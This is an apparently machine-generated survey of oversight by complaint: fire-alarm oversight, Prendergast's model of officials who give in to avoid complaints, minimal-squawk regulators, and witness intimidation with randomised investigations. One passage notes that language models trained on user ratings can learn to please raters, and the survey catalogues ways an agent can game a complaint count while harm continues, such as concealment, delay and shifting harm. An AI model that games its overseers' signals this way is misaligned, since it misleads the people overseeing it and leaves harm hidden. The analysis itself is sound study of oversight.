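# Strategic agents that learn to avoid triggering complaints

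## Oversight by complaint and the ways to quiet it

In oversight by complaint, a person or body with authority leaves decisions to someone else and reviews them only when an outsider objects. Legislatures oversee many government agencies this way. Police chiefs get part of what they know about their officers from complaints, and companies get part of what they know about their AI systems the same way when those systems answer more questions than any staff could read. Relying on complaints saves the overseer a lot of inspection, but it also gives the party being overseen a reason to prevent complaints, whether by doing less harm or by other means.

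*Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) gives the example of a professor who leaves the grading of a course to a teaching assistant. The professor is the principal, who delegates a decision and oversees it. The assistant is the agent, who decides on the principal's behalf. The students are complainants, whose reports can bring a decision to the principal's attention. Students complain about unexpectedly low grades but not about unexpectedly high ones, so the professor hears about only one kind of mistake. An assistant who wants to avoid complaints can grade carefully or generously, and the two look much the same to the professor.

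Both count as complaint avoidance, which is any behaviour that lowers the number of complaints, whether or not it lowers harm. The generous assistant also causes silent harm, meaning harm that produces no complaint. When grades decide who gets a scholarship, an undeserved top grade takes it from another student, who never finds out.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways the US Congress oversees the agencies it creates. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, to find and correct violations and discourage new ones. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and organised groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of violating what Congress wanted, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts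 or Congress itself. Many political scientists in the early 1980s thought Congress had lost control of its agencies because its committees seemed to do so little inspecting. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that these critics had looked for police-patrol oversight and missed the fire-alarm kind.

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) has examples of both patrol and alarm oversight. The appropriations subcommittees patrol when they question agency heads at the yearly budget hearings. The alarm example is from 2014, when CNN and the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs reported long waits for care at some veterans' health facilities and the deaths of veterans on the waiting lists. Congress responded vigorously, with an investigation and a new law, but the alarm reached it only after people had died.

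McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators do better with alarms than with patrols. A patrol spends much of its time on decisions that violated nothing and hurt none of the legislator's supporters, whereas an alarm brings the legislator a constituent with a grievance, and credit for helping. A patrol also misses every violation outside its sample. And much of the cost of an alarm system falls on the outsiders who watch for violations, and on the agencies and courts that deal with them. These are all advantages to legislators, and the comparison leaves out harm to people who support no legislator or have no way to complain.

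The argument also involves deterrence. As Kriner (2009) summarises it in *Can Enhanced Oversight Repair "The Broken Branch"?*, officials who expect interest groups to sound the alarm will be reluctant to stray, so an observer will see little active oversight. But the observer would see equally little if Congress had lost interest, and Kriner's count suggests that this happens. He found about fifty critical hearings on the Iraq war between the invasion in March 2003 and the end of Republican control of Congress in early 2007, and sixty-five in the first fifteen months of Democratic control. Most of the abuses that the new majority investigated had been known well before the election, but Congress had chosen not to respond.

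How much control any of this gives Congress is still in dispute. There is some evidence that direct attention works. In *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, Ban and Hill (2023) found that improper payments by federal agencies to contractors and clients fell after congressional hearings on the issue. Overpaid contractors are unlikely to complain, so oversight that relies on complaints would probably miss this problem.

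### When an overseer can learn from an alarm

People who complain may have reasons to mislead. In *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) asked when a legislator can learn anything from a complaint. They were responding to a worry they found in the sociologist Max Weber, that officials know so much more than legislators that to delegate is to abdicate. A legislator can inspect in person, but that takes the time and effort that delegation was meant to save. Relying on the official's own report is less work, but the official may withhold the useful part. The remaining source is informed outsiders, who have interests of their own.

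Their model places policies on a line from 0 to 1, and the legislator wants the outcome as close as possible to a favourite point on that line. An agency has proposed a replacement for the existing policy, but the legislator does not know where on the line the proposal lies. An outsider, called the fire alarm, does know, and says either that the proposal is better for the legislator than the existing policy or that it is worse. With probability *v* a third party then reveals the truth, and an outsider who has lied pays a penalty *t*. The legislator may also pay for a direct inspection before accepting or rejecting the proposal.

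Suppose the existing policy is at 0.6, the legislator's favourite point is at 0.3, the penalty is 0.5 and the chance of exposure is 0.2. The expected penalty, *t* × *v*, is then 0.1, in the same units as distance along the line. An outsider can never gain more from swapping one policy for another than the distance between them, so no outsider will lie about a proposal within 0.1 of the existing policy. When the message is "better", the legislator can therefore rule out every point between 0.6 and 0.7. The message may still be false, but only if the proposal is beyond 0.7 and the outsider thought the gain from lying was worth the expected penalty.

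Four conditions help the legislator learn from the alarm. One is a penalty for lying. Another is action that takes money or effort, because a person who takes it shows that the stakes justify the expense. The legislator also learns more from an outsider who is likely to want the same outcome, and more when somebody is likely to check the message, such as a rival group eager to expose a lie. Outside a few extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient. But if all four are absent, the legislator learns nothing from the alarm, and if inspection is also too expensive, delegation amounts to abdication.

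Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, a comment published alongside the article, doubted that the preferences in the article's main illustration fit regulation. In that illustration, the outsiders' favourite policies lay between those of Congress and the agency. In regulation, the outsiders are usually the winners and losers, such as polluters and the people who breathe the pollution, and both want something more extreme than either Congress or the agency does. If Bawn is right, a regulator's overseer can seldom count on a complainant who shares its aims, and must rely more on penalties, costs and cross-checks. Cameron and Gordon describe a related problem in the American courts, which Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec analysed in 2014. A lower-court judge can dissent to alert the Supreme Court to a bad ruling, but a judge with extreme views may dissent so often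 that the Supreme Court stops listening.

All of this concerns whether to believe a complaint once someone has made it. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, the outsider always knows what the agency has proposed and always sends a message, but many people harmed by a decision neither know what was proposed nor complain.

### The complaint count as a product

Between a harm and a complaint on the principal's desk there are several steps, and a case can drop out at any of them. Someone must notice the harm, trace it to the agent and decide to report it, and an office must record the report. This gives a product:

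complaints = harms × chance of notice × chance of tracing × chance of report × chance of record

Each chance applies only to the cases that passed the previous step. The product is meant for explanation and is not an estimated model. It leaves out cases where several people complain about the same harm, as well as complaints about decisions that harmed nobody, which are discussed separately below.

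Suppose an agent causes 1,000 harms a year. The people affected notice half of them, trace 80% of those to the agent, and report a quarter of those they trace. If the office records every report, the principal receives 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 100 complaints. The agent then moves 600 of the harms onto people who are just as good at noticing and tracing but report only 5% of the harms they trace. Those 600 harms produce 12 complaints, and the other 400 produce 40. The total drops from 100 to 52, although the agent still causes 1,000 harms.

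Differences in reporting as large as this can arise even when people mind equally. Bawn notes that when Congress designs an agency's procedures, it can make access easier for the groups it wants to help. She also points out that an organised interest has the expertise to understand what an agency is proposing, while an unorganised one must first make an effort to find out. Consumers may therefore be less likely than producers to notice a problem in the first place.

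### Seven responses

Lowering any factor in the product lowers the complaint count. The table applies six responses to the agent with 1,000 harms and 100 complaints, and each roughly halves the complaints the principal sees.

| Response | What changes | Complaints | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less harm | The agent causes half as many harms | 50 | 500 |
| Disengagement | The agent handles half as many cases | 50 | 500, plus the harm from neglected cases |
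| Concealment | People notice 25% of harms, down from 50% | 50 | 1,000 |
| Delay | Half the harms come to light after the year's count | 50 | 1,000 |
| Shifting harm | 600 harms fall on people who report 5% of the time | 52 | 1,000 |
| Discouraging reports | People report 12.5% of traced harms, down from 25% | 50 | 1,000 |

Disengagement, avoiding complaints by acting less, is the hardest of these to judge. A teaching assistant who sets fewer graded exercises has fewer grades to defend. The students lose practice, but none of them can identify an exercise that the assistant never set. Sometimes the agent was doing too much to begin with, and doing less is an improvement.

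An agent can conceal a problem by keeping people from noticing it or from tracing it to the agent. The assistant might return grades without comments, so that a student cannot find the error, or might blame the department's marking scheme. Delay overlaps with concealment but does not require secrecy. It can work if the principal judges the agent before the consequences arrive. Cameron and Gordon cite theoretical work on elected politicians in which voters can see what a politician does, but the results are late or obscure. The politician may then take a popular action while knowing that it will hurt voters.

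Discouraging reports raises a different problem, because a rule that does so can also serve a good purpose. Suppose the assistant announces that anyone who asks for a regrade may end up with a lower mark. In Lupia and McCubbins's terms, this penalizes frivolous complaints, so the professor has more reason to believe the ones that remain. It will also silence some students who have a sound case but don't want to take the risk, and the professor will never hear their complaints. The assistant can also suppress complaints less visibly at the recording step, by settling every objection in the corridor so that nobody writes anything down.

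The seventh response, capitulation, is missing from the table because the product covers only complaints about real harms. People also complain about decisions that were right. Suppose the agent in the example correctly refuses 400 requests a year and 60 of the applicants complain, which brings the total to 160. If the agent gives those 60 people what they want, against its own judgement, the count returns to 100. Each concession does some harm to a budget or to the next person in the queue, and hardly anyone will notice it. Canice Prendergast's 2003 model of officials is built on this asymmetry, since clients in it complain about refusals but never about undeserved benefits.

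Epstein and O'Halloran (1995) showed in a formal model of lobbying that the mere threat of sounding an alarm can win an interest group policy concessions. Lobbying in the model also narrows the gap between what the agency and Congress know, so a concession does not prove that the public was worse off. But a principal who counts only the alarms actually sounded will underestimate how much potential complainants have shaped the agent's decisions.

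### Goodhart's law, and strategy without intention

In the numerical example, the principal receives one complaint for every ten harms. While the agent has no reason to care about the number of complaints, that ratio may hold fairly steady, and a principal who sees complaints halve can reasonably conclude that harm has halved. Once the principal rewards a low count, the agent has a reason to lower the ratio as well as the harm. Shifting 600 harms to people who seldom report lowers the ratio from 10% to 5.2%, and a principal who still multiplies complaints by ten will believe that 480 harms have disappeared. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once someone uses it as a target.

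This is only a tendency. If careful work is easier for the agent than any of the alternatives, the agent will work carefully, and complaints and harm will both fall. McCubbins and Schwartz's deterrence argument fits that case. If some other response is easier, the number of complaints and the amount of harm will diverge, and how far depends partly on what else the principal can see. A complaint count alone is a very coarse signal, and Lohmann and Hopenhayn (1998), in *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk*, argue that regulators' decisions become biased and inconsistent when an overseer relies on simple instruments and on signals too coarse for a complex field.

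None of the seven responses requires deliberate scheming. Behaviour is "strategic" here if it responds to the complaint process, so that it would change if different people could complain, or if complaining became easier or harder. Deliberate calculation can produce such behaviour, but so can selection. Suppose a department has ten strict graders and ten lenient ones, none of whom ever changes how they grade. Each term, a strict grader has a 50% chance of drawing a complaint and a lenient grader a 10% chance, and the department does not rehire anyone who draws one. After three terms, it can expect to have about one of the strict graders and seven of the lenient ones left. Complaints have then made the department's grading more lenient, even though no grader took them into account.

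Training can change a single system the way rehiring changes a department. Reinforcement learning makes an AI model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high score, called the reward. When the score comes from users' ratings, language models can learn to please the people who rate them, even though nobody asked for that. Intention still matters for both blame and remedies. A rule against deliberately discouraging complaints would apply to an assistant who threatens students, but not to anyone in the department of lenient graders, where the only remedy is to change the rehiring policy.

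## Models of officials who fear complaints

The lenient graders kept their jobs without planning anything, but an official who plans ahead has a choice when a request should be refused. Refusing it risks a complaint, while approving it risks only that someone will later inspect an approval nobody objected to. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, modelled this choice and worked out how a principal should respond.

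### The official, the client and the principal

The official decides whether to give a client something they want, such as an unemployment benefit, a visa or a medical test. Arrests also fit, since the suspect wants the officer not to make one. Half of all clients qualify. Society gains one unit from each correct decision and nothing from a mistake, so a wrongful approval is as bad as a wrongful refusal.

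The official studies the case and forms a view, which is right with probability *q*, between a half and one. Effort raises *q*, but the principal cannot see effort. The client knows the truth but wants the benefit either way. Complaining costs the client a tiny amount, and an investigation always finds the truth. A client whom the official rightly refused therefore gains nothing by complaining, and one who got the benefit by mistake could lose it, so only clients whom the official wrongly refused complain.

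The principal first commits to a salary, a penalty for discovered mistakes, and a set of investigation rates. The official then decides, the client complains or keeps quiet, and the principal investigates at the promised rate. If an investigation uncovers a mistake, the principal reverses the decision and the official pays the penalty; otherwise the decision stands.

The principal can investigate different types of case at different rates. Prendergast writes 0 for a refusal and 1 for an approval, *c* for a complaint and *n* for none. So *r*(0,c) is the chance that the principal investigates a refusal that drew a complaint, and *r*(1,n) is the chance that the principal investigates an approval that drew none. A refusal without a complaint needs no investigation, because the client's silence shows that the refusal was right.

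### The risk in an honest refusal

Suppose the official's information points to a refusal. If the official refuses, there is a chance of 1−*q* that this is a mistake. The client will then complain, and the principal will investigate with probability *r*(0,c). If the official approves the request instead, nobody complains. But the approval is a mistake with probability *q*, and the principal will catch it with probability *r*(1,n). The official will therefore refuse honestly only if

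(1−*q*) · *r*(0,c) ≤ *q* · *r*(1,n)

The size of the penalty cancels out because it multiplies both sides. If a principal doubles the penalty, giving in and refusing both become more frightening by the same proportion.

Whether the condition holds depends on how often the principal investigates, which depends on the cost of investigating. Prendergast's main example has quadratic costs, so investigating a type of case at rate *r* costs *r*²/2 per case. The marginal cost of raising the rate is then *r*, and the marginal benefit is the chance that the case contains a mistake. Leaving aside how the official will react, the principal should set each rate equal to that chance. A complaint always means a mistake, so the efficient rate for complaints is 1. When *q* is 0.8, one approval in five is a mistake, so the efficient rate for approvals is 0.2.

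At these rates, an honest refusal carries a 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 chance of a penalty and giving in carries a 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 chance, so the official will give in and approve. The result is the same for other values of *q* below 1. With quadratic costs, the official refuses only if 1−*q* ≤ *q*(1−*q*), which fails for every such *q*, so an official with any doubt at all prefers to approve.

Among 1,000 applications, 500 of them from people who qualify, an honest official makes 100 wrongful refusals and 100 wrongful approvals. At the efficient rates, the principal would correct all the wrongful refusals and 20 of the wrongful approvals, leaving 80 mistakes. An official who responds to those same rates by approving everyone makes 500 mistakes, and the principal's inspections catch 100 of them, leaving 400. This official receives no complaints and has no reason to read the files.

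### Ignoring valid complaints on purpose

To get honest refusals, the principal has to make complaints less dangerous to the official or unearned approvals more so. Changing only the complaint rate would mean cutting it from 1 to 0.8. Changing only the approval rate would mean raising it from 0.2 to 0.25. It is cheaper to do some of each, because a small departure from an efficient rate costs very little and a large one costs disproportionately more. With quadratic costs the best workable rates are

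*r*(0,c) = *q* / (1−*q*+*q*²) and *r*(1,n) = (1−*q*) / (1−*q*+*q*²)

For *q* = 0.8, these are about 0.95 and 0.24. The official now faces a 0.19 chance of a penalty with either choice, which is just enough to make the official refuse honestly.

In the example of 1,000 applications, the principal now investigates 95 of the 100 complaints and about 119 of the 500 approvals, finding 24 mistakes among the approvals. That is 214 investigations instead of the 200 under the efficient rates, and they correct 119 mistakes instead of 120. Prendergast proves that, under quadratic costs, the principal generally investigates more and corrects less than under the efficient rates. Those rates assumed an honest official, and using them here would have left the principal with 400 mistakes instead of 81.

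The five people whose complaints the principal ignores were all denied something they were entitled to, and the principal could have confirmed this by investigating. The principal ignores their complaints so that the official remains willing to refuse anyone at all.

The adjustment is larger when the official is less sure of the facts.

| Chance the official is right (*q*) | Penalty risk at efficient rates: refusing / giving in | Complaints investigated: efficient / workable | Approvals inspected: efficient / workable |
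|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 / 0.24 | 1 / 0.79 | 0.40 / 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 / 0.21 | 1 / 0.89 | 0.30 / 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 / 0.16 | 1 / 0.95 | 0.20 / 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 1 / 0.99 | 0.10 / 0.11 |

In the model, the principal takes complaints about a poor official less seriously than complaints about a good one, contrary to what one would expect. A poor official has more to fear from each refusal, so the principal has to overlook more complaints to prevent capitulation, and partly compensates by inspecting more approvals.

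Prendergast considers an official who can only guess if he makes no effort, but for whom effort is almost no burden. The principal does better to abolish the penalty unless effort would raise *q* above about 0.53. Without the penalty, the official has no reason to give in to anyone, but also no reason to work. If effort would raise *q* to just above 0.53, the principal leaves about 30% of complaints uninvestigated.

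The same reasoning leads to delay. The gap between the two risks is 0.04 when *q* is 0.8 and only 0.01 when it is 0.9, so an official who has had longer to gather information is less tempted to give in. Waiting also postpones the benefit of a decision, so even without any fear of complaints there would be a best moment to stop gathering information and decide. Prendergast shows that the principal should make the official wait beyond that moment, because the extra certainty also reduces the temptation to give in.

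Both rate changes also bias oversight against clients, because fewer wrongly refused clients get their decision reversed and more wrongly approved ones lose the benefit. About 571 of the 1,000 applicants end up with the benefit, compared with 580 if the official had been honest under the efficient rates. The bias is only relative to that benchmark, since even this stricter regime gives the benefit to more people than the 500 who qualify.

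Prendergast says that the paper does not excuse every kind of bureaucratic inefficiency, and the model helps distinguish some excusable cases from inexcusable ones. An agency that ignores some complaints to protect honest refusals should also inspect its approvals more than seems necessary. The model does not justify ignoring complaints if the agency never inspects its approvals.

In *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective*, a Chicago Booth article about the research, Prendergast explains that officials may respond to more supervision "by just staying out of trouble". Prendergast later interpreted the behaviour of the Los Angeles police in the same way. The article's advice is to assure officials that they will not suffer for making a client unhappy. Another approach is to choose officials differently. Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, considers officials who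 work hard because they care about the job, and finds that they should not be neutral. Some agencies do best with officials who favour clients more than the principal does, and others with officials who are more hostile to clients. However, the people who apply may not have the bias that the agency needs.

### Minimal squawk

The principal in Prendergast's model can promise to overlook some complaints, but many officials also care what colleagues and future employers think, and those people make no such promise.

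The economist George Hilton argued in 1972 that American regulators kept the firms they regulated content because they did not expect to be reappointed and hoped for jobs in the industry later. He called this "minimal squawk" behaviour. Legislation has since blocked most such moves into industry, but Leaver (2009), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, showed that a wish to avoid criticism can have a similar effect on officials who otherwise want to serve the public.

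The working-paper version, Leaver (2007), describes a game between a regulator, a firm and an evaluator, who may be a future employer or a group of professional peers. The firm's costs are low or high with equal probability, and only the firm knows which. The regulator sees imperfect evidence about the costs and makes either a tough decision, such as opening a review to cut the firm's prices, or a generous one, such as leaving prices alone. The tough decision is right when costs are low and the generous one is right when they are high, but the firm always prefers the generous one. Half of regulators are more able, meaning that their evidence is more accurate. Regulators know their own type, but the evaluator does not. The regulator wants to make a good decision and to have the evaluator believe that they are able.

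The firm first announces which decisions it will publicise. Its best plan is to publicise tough decisions that turn out to be wrong and to stay quiet about generous ones. The evaluator can then judge every tough decision, because the firm's silence about one implies that it was right. The evaluator learns nothing about the quality of generous decisions.

Suppose that able regulators read the evidence correctly 90% of the time and less able ones 60% of the time, and that everyone follows the evidence. The evaluator should then rate a regulator 60% likely to be able after a tough decision that was right, 20% after a tough decision that was wrong, and 50% after a generous decision. When the evidence indicates low costs, a less able regulator can expect an average rating of 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44% from being tough, and a certain 50% from being generous. An able regulator can expect 56% from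 being tough. The firm's threat therefore deters only less able regulators from being tough, because they can expect a better rating if they are generous.

They will not necessarily do so. Being tough when the evidence calls for it also raises a less able regulator's chance of a good decision from 40% to 60%. With these figures, concern for reputation outweighs this gain only if the regulator values going from "certainly not able" to "certainly able" more than about 3.3 times as much as making one good decision. Below that point, all regulators follow the evidence and the firm's threat has no effect.

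Above it, less able regulators mix generous and tough decisions in equilibrium, and are generous too often. If they were never tough, a tough decision would prove that a regulator was able, and every less able regulator would want to make one. With the same figures, they still act on evidence of low costs at least 87% of the time, however much they care about reputation. If able regulators were almost never wrong and the others were almost guessing, the minimum would fall to about half. Leaver's regulators give in much less completely than Prendergast's official does at the efficient rates.

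The direction of the bias depends on which mistakes come to light. If only generous mistakes came to light, less able regulators would be too tough. If the evaluator saw the quality of every decision, or of none, there would be no bias. Leaver therefore suggests subsidising consumer forums, which could expose mistakes in the firm's favour, and making more use of independent public audits that publicise good decisions as well as bad ones.

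Leaver's model differs from regulatory capture, the theory associated with the economist George Stigler, in which regulators in effect sell their decisions to the industry. In Leaver's model, the firm pays nothing, its threat is legal, and the regulator gives in to protect its own reputation. The model also differs from Epstein and O'Halloran's account of lobbying, where an agency makes concessions to keep Congress from vetoing its policy.

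The remedies for the two problems conflict. People who worry about capture tend to favour short terms of office, which leave less time for a corrupt relationship to develop. In Leaver's model short terms do harm, because a regulator who will soon need another job cares more about what the evaluator thinks. Leaver's data on American utility regulators fit this explanation better than the capture explanation. Leaver does not conclude that regulators should have jobs for life, because firms might turn to bribery if the threat of bad publicity stopped working.

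### How much depends on the assumptions

Both models show that capitulation can be rational, but the strength of the temptation depends on details. In Prendergast's model, it depends heavily on the cost of inspection. Suppose the cost were *r*³/3, so that inspecting at a low rate is cheaper than before. The principal would then want to inspect about 45% of approvals when *q* is 0.8. Giving in would carry a 0.36 chance of a penalty, well above the 0.20 for an honest refusal, and the principal could investigate every complaint without ill effect. This is consistent with Prendergast's general result, in which the distortions arise only when the efficient rates fail the condition for an honest refusal. They always fail it when costs are quadratic, but real inspection costs need not be.

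Prendergast also assumes that only the client can complain, but acknowledges that this is sometimes unrealistic, since a crime victim can complain when an officer fails to make an arrest. The model fits best when the people harmed by a mistaken approval do not know about it or are too poorly organised to object, as with taxpayers who fund an undeserved benefit.

Even a few third-party complaints about wrongful approvals can make a large difference. Suppose the principal investigates all of these complaints. In the quadratic example with *q* = 0.8, an extension of Prendergast's calculation shows that third parties need to complain about only about 8% of wrongful approvals. The risk from giving in then reaches 0.20, and the official can refuse honestly at the efficient rates. An official who is mistaken more often would have to face more complaints. When *q* is 0.6, the required share is roughly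 57%.

Prendergast also assumes that investigations never err, which rules out nuisance complaints from people who know that the refusal was right but hope for a mistaken verdict. Suppose instead that every refused client complains, the principal investigates every complaint, and one investigation in ten reaches the wrong conclusion. If *q* is 0.8 and the principal still inspects 20% of approvals, the risk from an honest refusal rises to 0.26, because the official can now be penalized for a correct refusal, while the risk from giving in falls to about 0.15.

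But a principal who knows that everyone complains has no reason to investigate every complaint. If investigations are accurate again but all refused clients still complain, a complaint shows only that the official said no. The principal should then inspect refusals and approvals alike at a rate of 0.2. An honest refusal carries a risk of 0.04 and giving in still carries 0.16, so officials are no longer tempted to give in. However, the principal now corrects only 40 of the 200 mistakes. Officials fear complaints because complaints are informative, so a principal who removes the fear by devaluing complaints loses most of their use.

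Other models do not assume a reliable investigator. In *Consumers' Complaints, the Nature of Corruption, and Social Welfare* (2013), victims of corruption report to supervisors who may themselves be corrupt. Adding honest supervisors does not always make society better off, and in some cases it helps only once there are enough of them. Angelucci and Russo propose a scheme that ties officials' pay to complaints, and find that it can deter both bribery and extortion even if the government cannot verify the complaints. However, their result is about officials who take or demand money, and does not show that the scheme would protect an official who honestly refuses someone a benefit.

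The hardest assumption to meet in practice may be that the principal keeps its promises. Once a complaint arrives, the official has already decided, and the principal knows that investigating will correct a real mistake. Ignoring the complaint only makes sense as part of a policy announced earlier. A minister or police chief would struggle to explain this to the person complaining or to a newspaper. If officials expect the principal to relent and investigate every complaint, they will again be tempted to give in.

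### When client and principal want the same thing

The results so far assume that clients want the benefit whether or not they qualify. Prendergast also considers clients who want the correct decision. They complain about every mistake, including mistaken approvals, and the principal investigates every complaint and no other cases. With *q* at 0.8, an official who follows the evidence has a 0.20 chance of a penalty, compared with 0.80 for going against it. The official therefore has an incentive to be honest, and the principal corrects all 200 mistakes with 200 investigations.

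Prendergast (2002), in *Consumers and Agency Problems*, makes the same distinction. When clients share the principal's aims, their feedback improves decisions, and giving them more information always helps. When they do not, feedback can make things worse, and it may be efficient to restrict their ability to complain. This earlier paper also explains the fear of investigation that the 2003 model assumes. Suppose an official's pay rises after an investigation that finds them right and falls by the same amount after one that finds them wrong. Because clients point out errors, the cases that reach an investigator are worse than average, so the official still prefers to avoid investigation.

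The 2003 paper argues that if clients want the right decision and know what it is, no official is needed, because the clients could choose for themselves. Principals therefore appoint officials mainly where clients would choose badly, which is also where clients complain selectively. On this argument, it is unfair to judge a police force by how well a department store handles complaints, because the police, unlike a store, deal with people they do not aim to satisfy, such as burglars.

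Charging a price can bring the two sides' interests closer together. A patient who pays part of the cost of a test has less reason to ask for one they don't need, though the charge also weakens their insurance. In other cases a price would defeat the purpose. If students could buy an A, they would have less reason to study. Prendergast (2016) argues in *Bureaucratic Responses* that agencies whose services have no price will often do the opposite of what an ordinary firm would, ignoring the most credible complaints, giving the worst service to the clients who value it most, and imposing the most red tape on clients who already know what they need.

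Charging a price also doesn't help if the principal cannot see what the customer got for it. A cinema can count its tickets but cannot easily check how old each customer was. An employee can therefore avoid an argument by letting a teenager into a film for adults, and the teenager, who has paid in full, will not complain.

There are also exceptions in the other direction, such as emergency calls. Wrongly refusing a caller may lead to a death, while a wasted journey does much less harm, so Prendergast thinks it can be best to let callers decide even though some will abuse this.

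The argument that aligned clients need no official depends on the clients knowing the right answer in advance, but many people find out only later. A patient may be unable to choose between two treatments but able to tell, a month later, that the doctor's choice has not worked. This patient needs the doctor's judgement and has no reason to hide the doctor's mistakes, so the patient's complaint can be both necessary and trustworthy.

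## Models of agents who influence what complainants see or dare to say

A badly treated patient may not complain, either for fear of losing the only doctor in town or because the patient blames the illness for harm the treatment caused. The official in Prendergast's model cannot exploit either problem, because wrongly refused clients always know the refusal was wrong and have nothing to fear from complaining. In other models, the agent has some influence over what complainants can see or dare to say.

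### Threats that cost nothing

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, analysed a case in which a principal suspects an agent of corruption and depends on a witness, such as a colleague, to report it. The agent never sees the report but does see whether an investigation follows, and can punish the witness if one does. The punishment might be a lost promotion, a lawsuit or, for a village that complains about a local project, the loss of public services.

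The principal moves first and commits to two investigation rates, σ₁ if the witness reports the agent and σ₀ if not. The agent then decides whether to be corrupt and what punishment to threaten. The witness sees both choices and decides whether to report.

If witnesses always told the truth, the principal would investigate every reported agent and nobody else. But under that policy, an investigation proves that the witness reported the agent. The agent can therefore threaten severe retaliation for reporting. The witness then keeps quiet, no investigation follows, and the agent never has to carry out the threat.

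The earlier working paper, *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014), has a numerical example. Corruption adds 5 to the agent's payoff, an investigation subtracts 10 if the agent is corrupt, and each unit of punishment the agent inflicts on the witness subtracts 20. A witness to corruption gains 4 from an investigation if they reported the corruption and 1 if they kept quiet. If the principal investigates all reported agents and no others, the agent can silence the witness by threatening just over 4 units of punishment, and keeps the full 5.

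If the principal also investigates 1% of unreported agents, the necessary threat barely changes. But the agent can no longer tell whether the witness caused an investigation, and so must sometimes punish a witness who kept quiet. The expected cost is 0.01 × (10 + 20 × 4.03), or about 0.9, so the agent still gains from corruption. If the principal investigates about 5.4% of unreported agents, the expected cost reaches 5 and the agent no longer gains. Agents are then honest and nobody retaliates, but the principal has to keep investigating 5.4% of honest agents.

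In this example, the principal can make a tiny saving by ignoring some reports. It does best to investigate 50% of reported agents and about 5.2% of the others. Investigating half of the reported agents is just enough to deter corruption, since 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the agent will pay less for a witness's silence when a report is less dangerous. The purpose is to keep witnesses willing to report, whereas Prendergast's principal overlooked some valid complaints to keep officials willing to refuse people. Chassang and Padró i Miquel accept that a government may prefer to investigate every report so that nobody suspects it of protecting the corrupt.

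Chassang and Padró i Miquel also describe a possible real case. Until 2004, the UK's Financial Reporting Review Panel investigated company accounts only after a credible complaint, so a company under investigation could guess that its own auditor had complained. The panel then began to investigate many companies each year regardless of complaints, and complaints rose from an average of 4 a year to about 50. They call this evidence only suggestive, partly because accounting standards were changing across Europe at the same time.

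The model assumes an agent with a lot of foresight. The agent must know the investigation rates, work out what would silence the witness, and make a threat that the witness expects the agent to carry out even when doing so no longer benefits the agent.

### Getting people to report before raising enforcement

Intimidation makes complaint counts hard to interpret. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that, if the principal uses only one pair of investigation rates, any complaint rate is compatible with any amount of corruption. Comparing complaint rates under two pairs can also mislead. In one of their examples, the principal starts investigating more, and the share of agents reported falls from 70% to 30% while the share who are corrupt rises from 0 to 30%. At first all the agents were honest, but malicious witnesses falsely accused 70% of them. The new rates end the false accusations. They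 also expose unreported agents to more investigations, which are unpleasant even for the innocent, so the other 30% have less reason to stay honest.

The principal can learn more by raising both rates in the same proportion. Suppose the principal investigates 20% of reported agents and 4% of the others, then doubles these rates to 40% and 8%. The ratio is still five to one, so an investigation reveals no more about the witness than before. If an agent stays corrupt or stays honest, the same witnesses will therefore report that agent as before. Any change in the share of agents reported must come from agents who have switched, and higher rates can only push agents towards honesty. If the share reported falls from 30% to 18%, at least 12% of all agents have stopped being corrupt.

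A rise from 18% to 30% would imply the same thing. An agent who used to threaten a witness into silence may have become honest and stopped making threats, leaving a malicious witness free to complain.

The method fails if fear keeps everyone silent, because there will be no reports before or after the change. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore advise principals to first lower the ratio between the two rates to get people reporting, and only then raise both rates until complaints fall. The principal must also wait for agents to react to the new rates, because the model predicts no change in reports until they do.

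A principal may find it hard to commit to random investigations, or to explain them. Another option is to add the randomness when recording the answers. Suppose 1,000 employees answer a question about whether their manager takes bribes, and 100 say yes. The recorder enters every "yes" as a complaint, along with a random 20% of the "no" answers. That gives 100 + 180 = 280 recorded complaints, or 28%. The principal can recover the share who said yes:

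(recorded rate − 20%) / (100% − 20%) = (28% − 20%) / 80% = 10%

An employee with a recorded complaint has only a 36% chance of having made one, so they can plausibly deny it. But the estimate is less precise, and with 1,000 answers its standard error roughly doubles, from 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points. The 10% is the share of people who said yes, which equals the true rate of bribe-taking only if everyone answered truthfully.

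In randomised response, an older technique that Warner introduced in 1965, respondents do the randomising themselves. A frightened respondent can ignore the instructions and always answer no, and if enough people do this, a "yes" becomes incriminating again. Randomising when answers are recorded prevents this. A survey experiment in Bangladesh, described below with the other field experiments, tested the idea.

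### Protecting one report among many

How much protection a witness gets from randomness depends on what the agent already knows. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, assume the worst case, in which an organisation knows about every other report and wants to find out whether one particular person filed one. They are especially concerned with AI developers, where employees and contractors are likely to notice many dangers before outsiders do.

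In this model, an auditor repeatedly chooses which of several organisations to inspect. The auditor must choose so that adding or removing a single report changes the probability of any pattern of audits by at most δ. If δ is 0.1, an organisation that thinks there is a 50% chance that someone reported it can raise its chance of guessing correctly to at most 55%.

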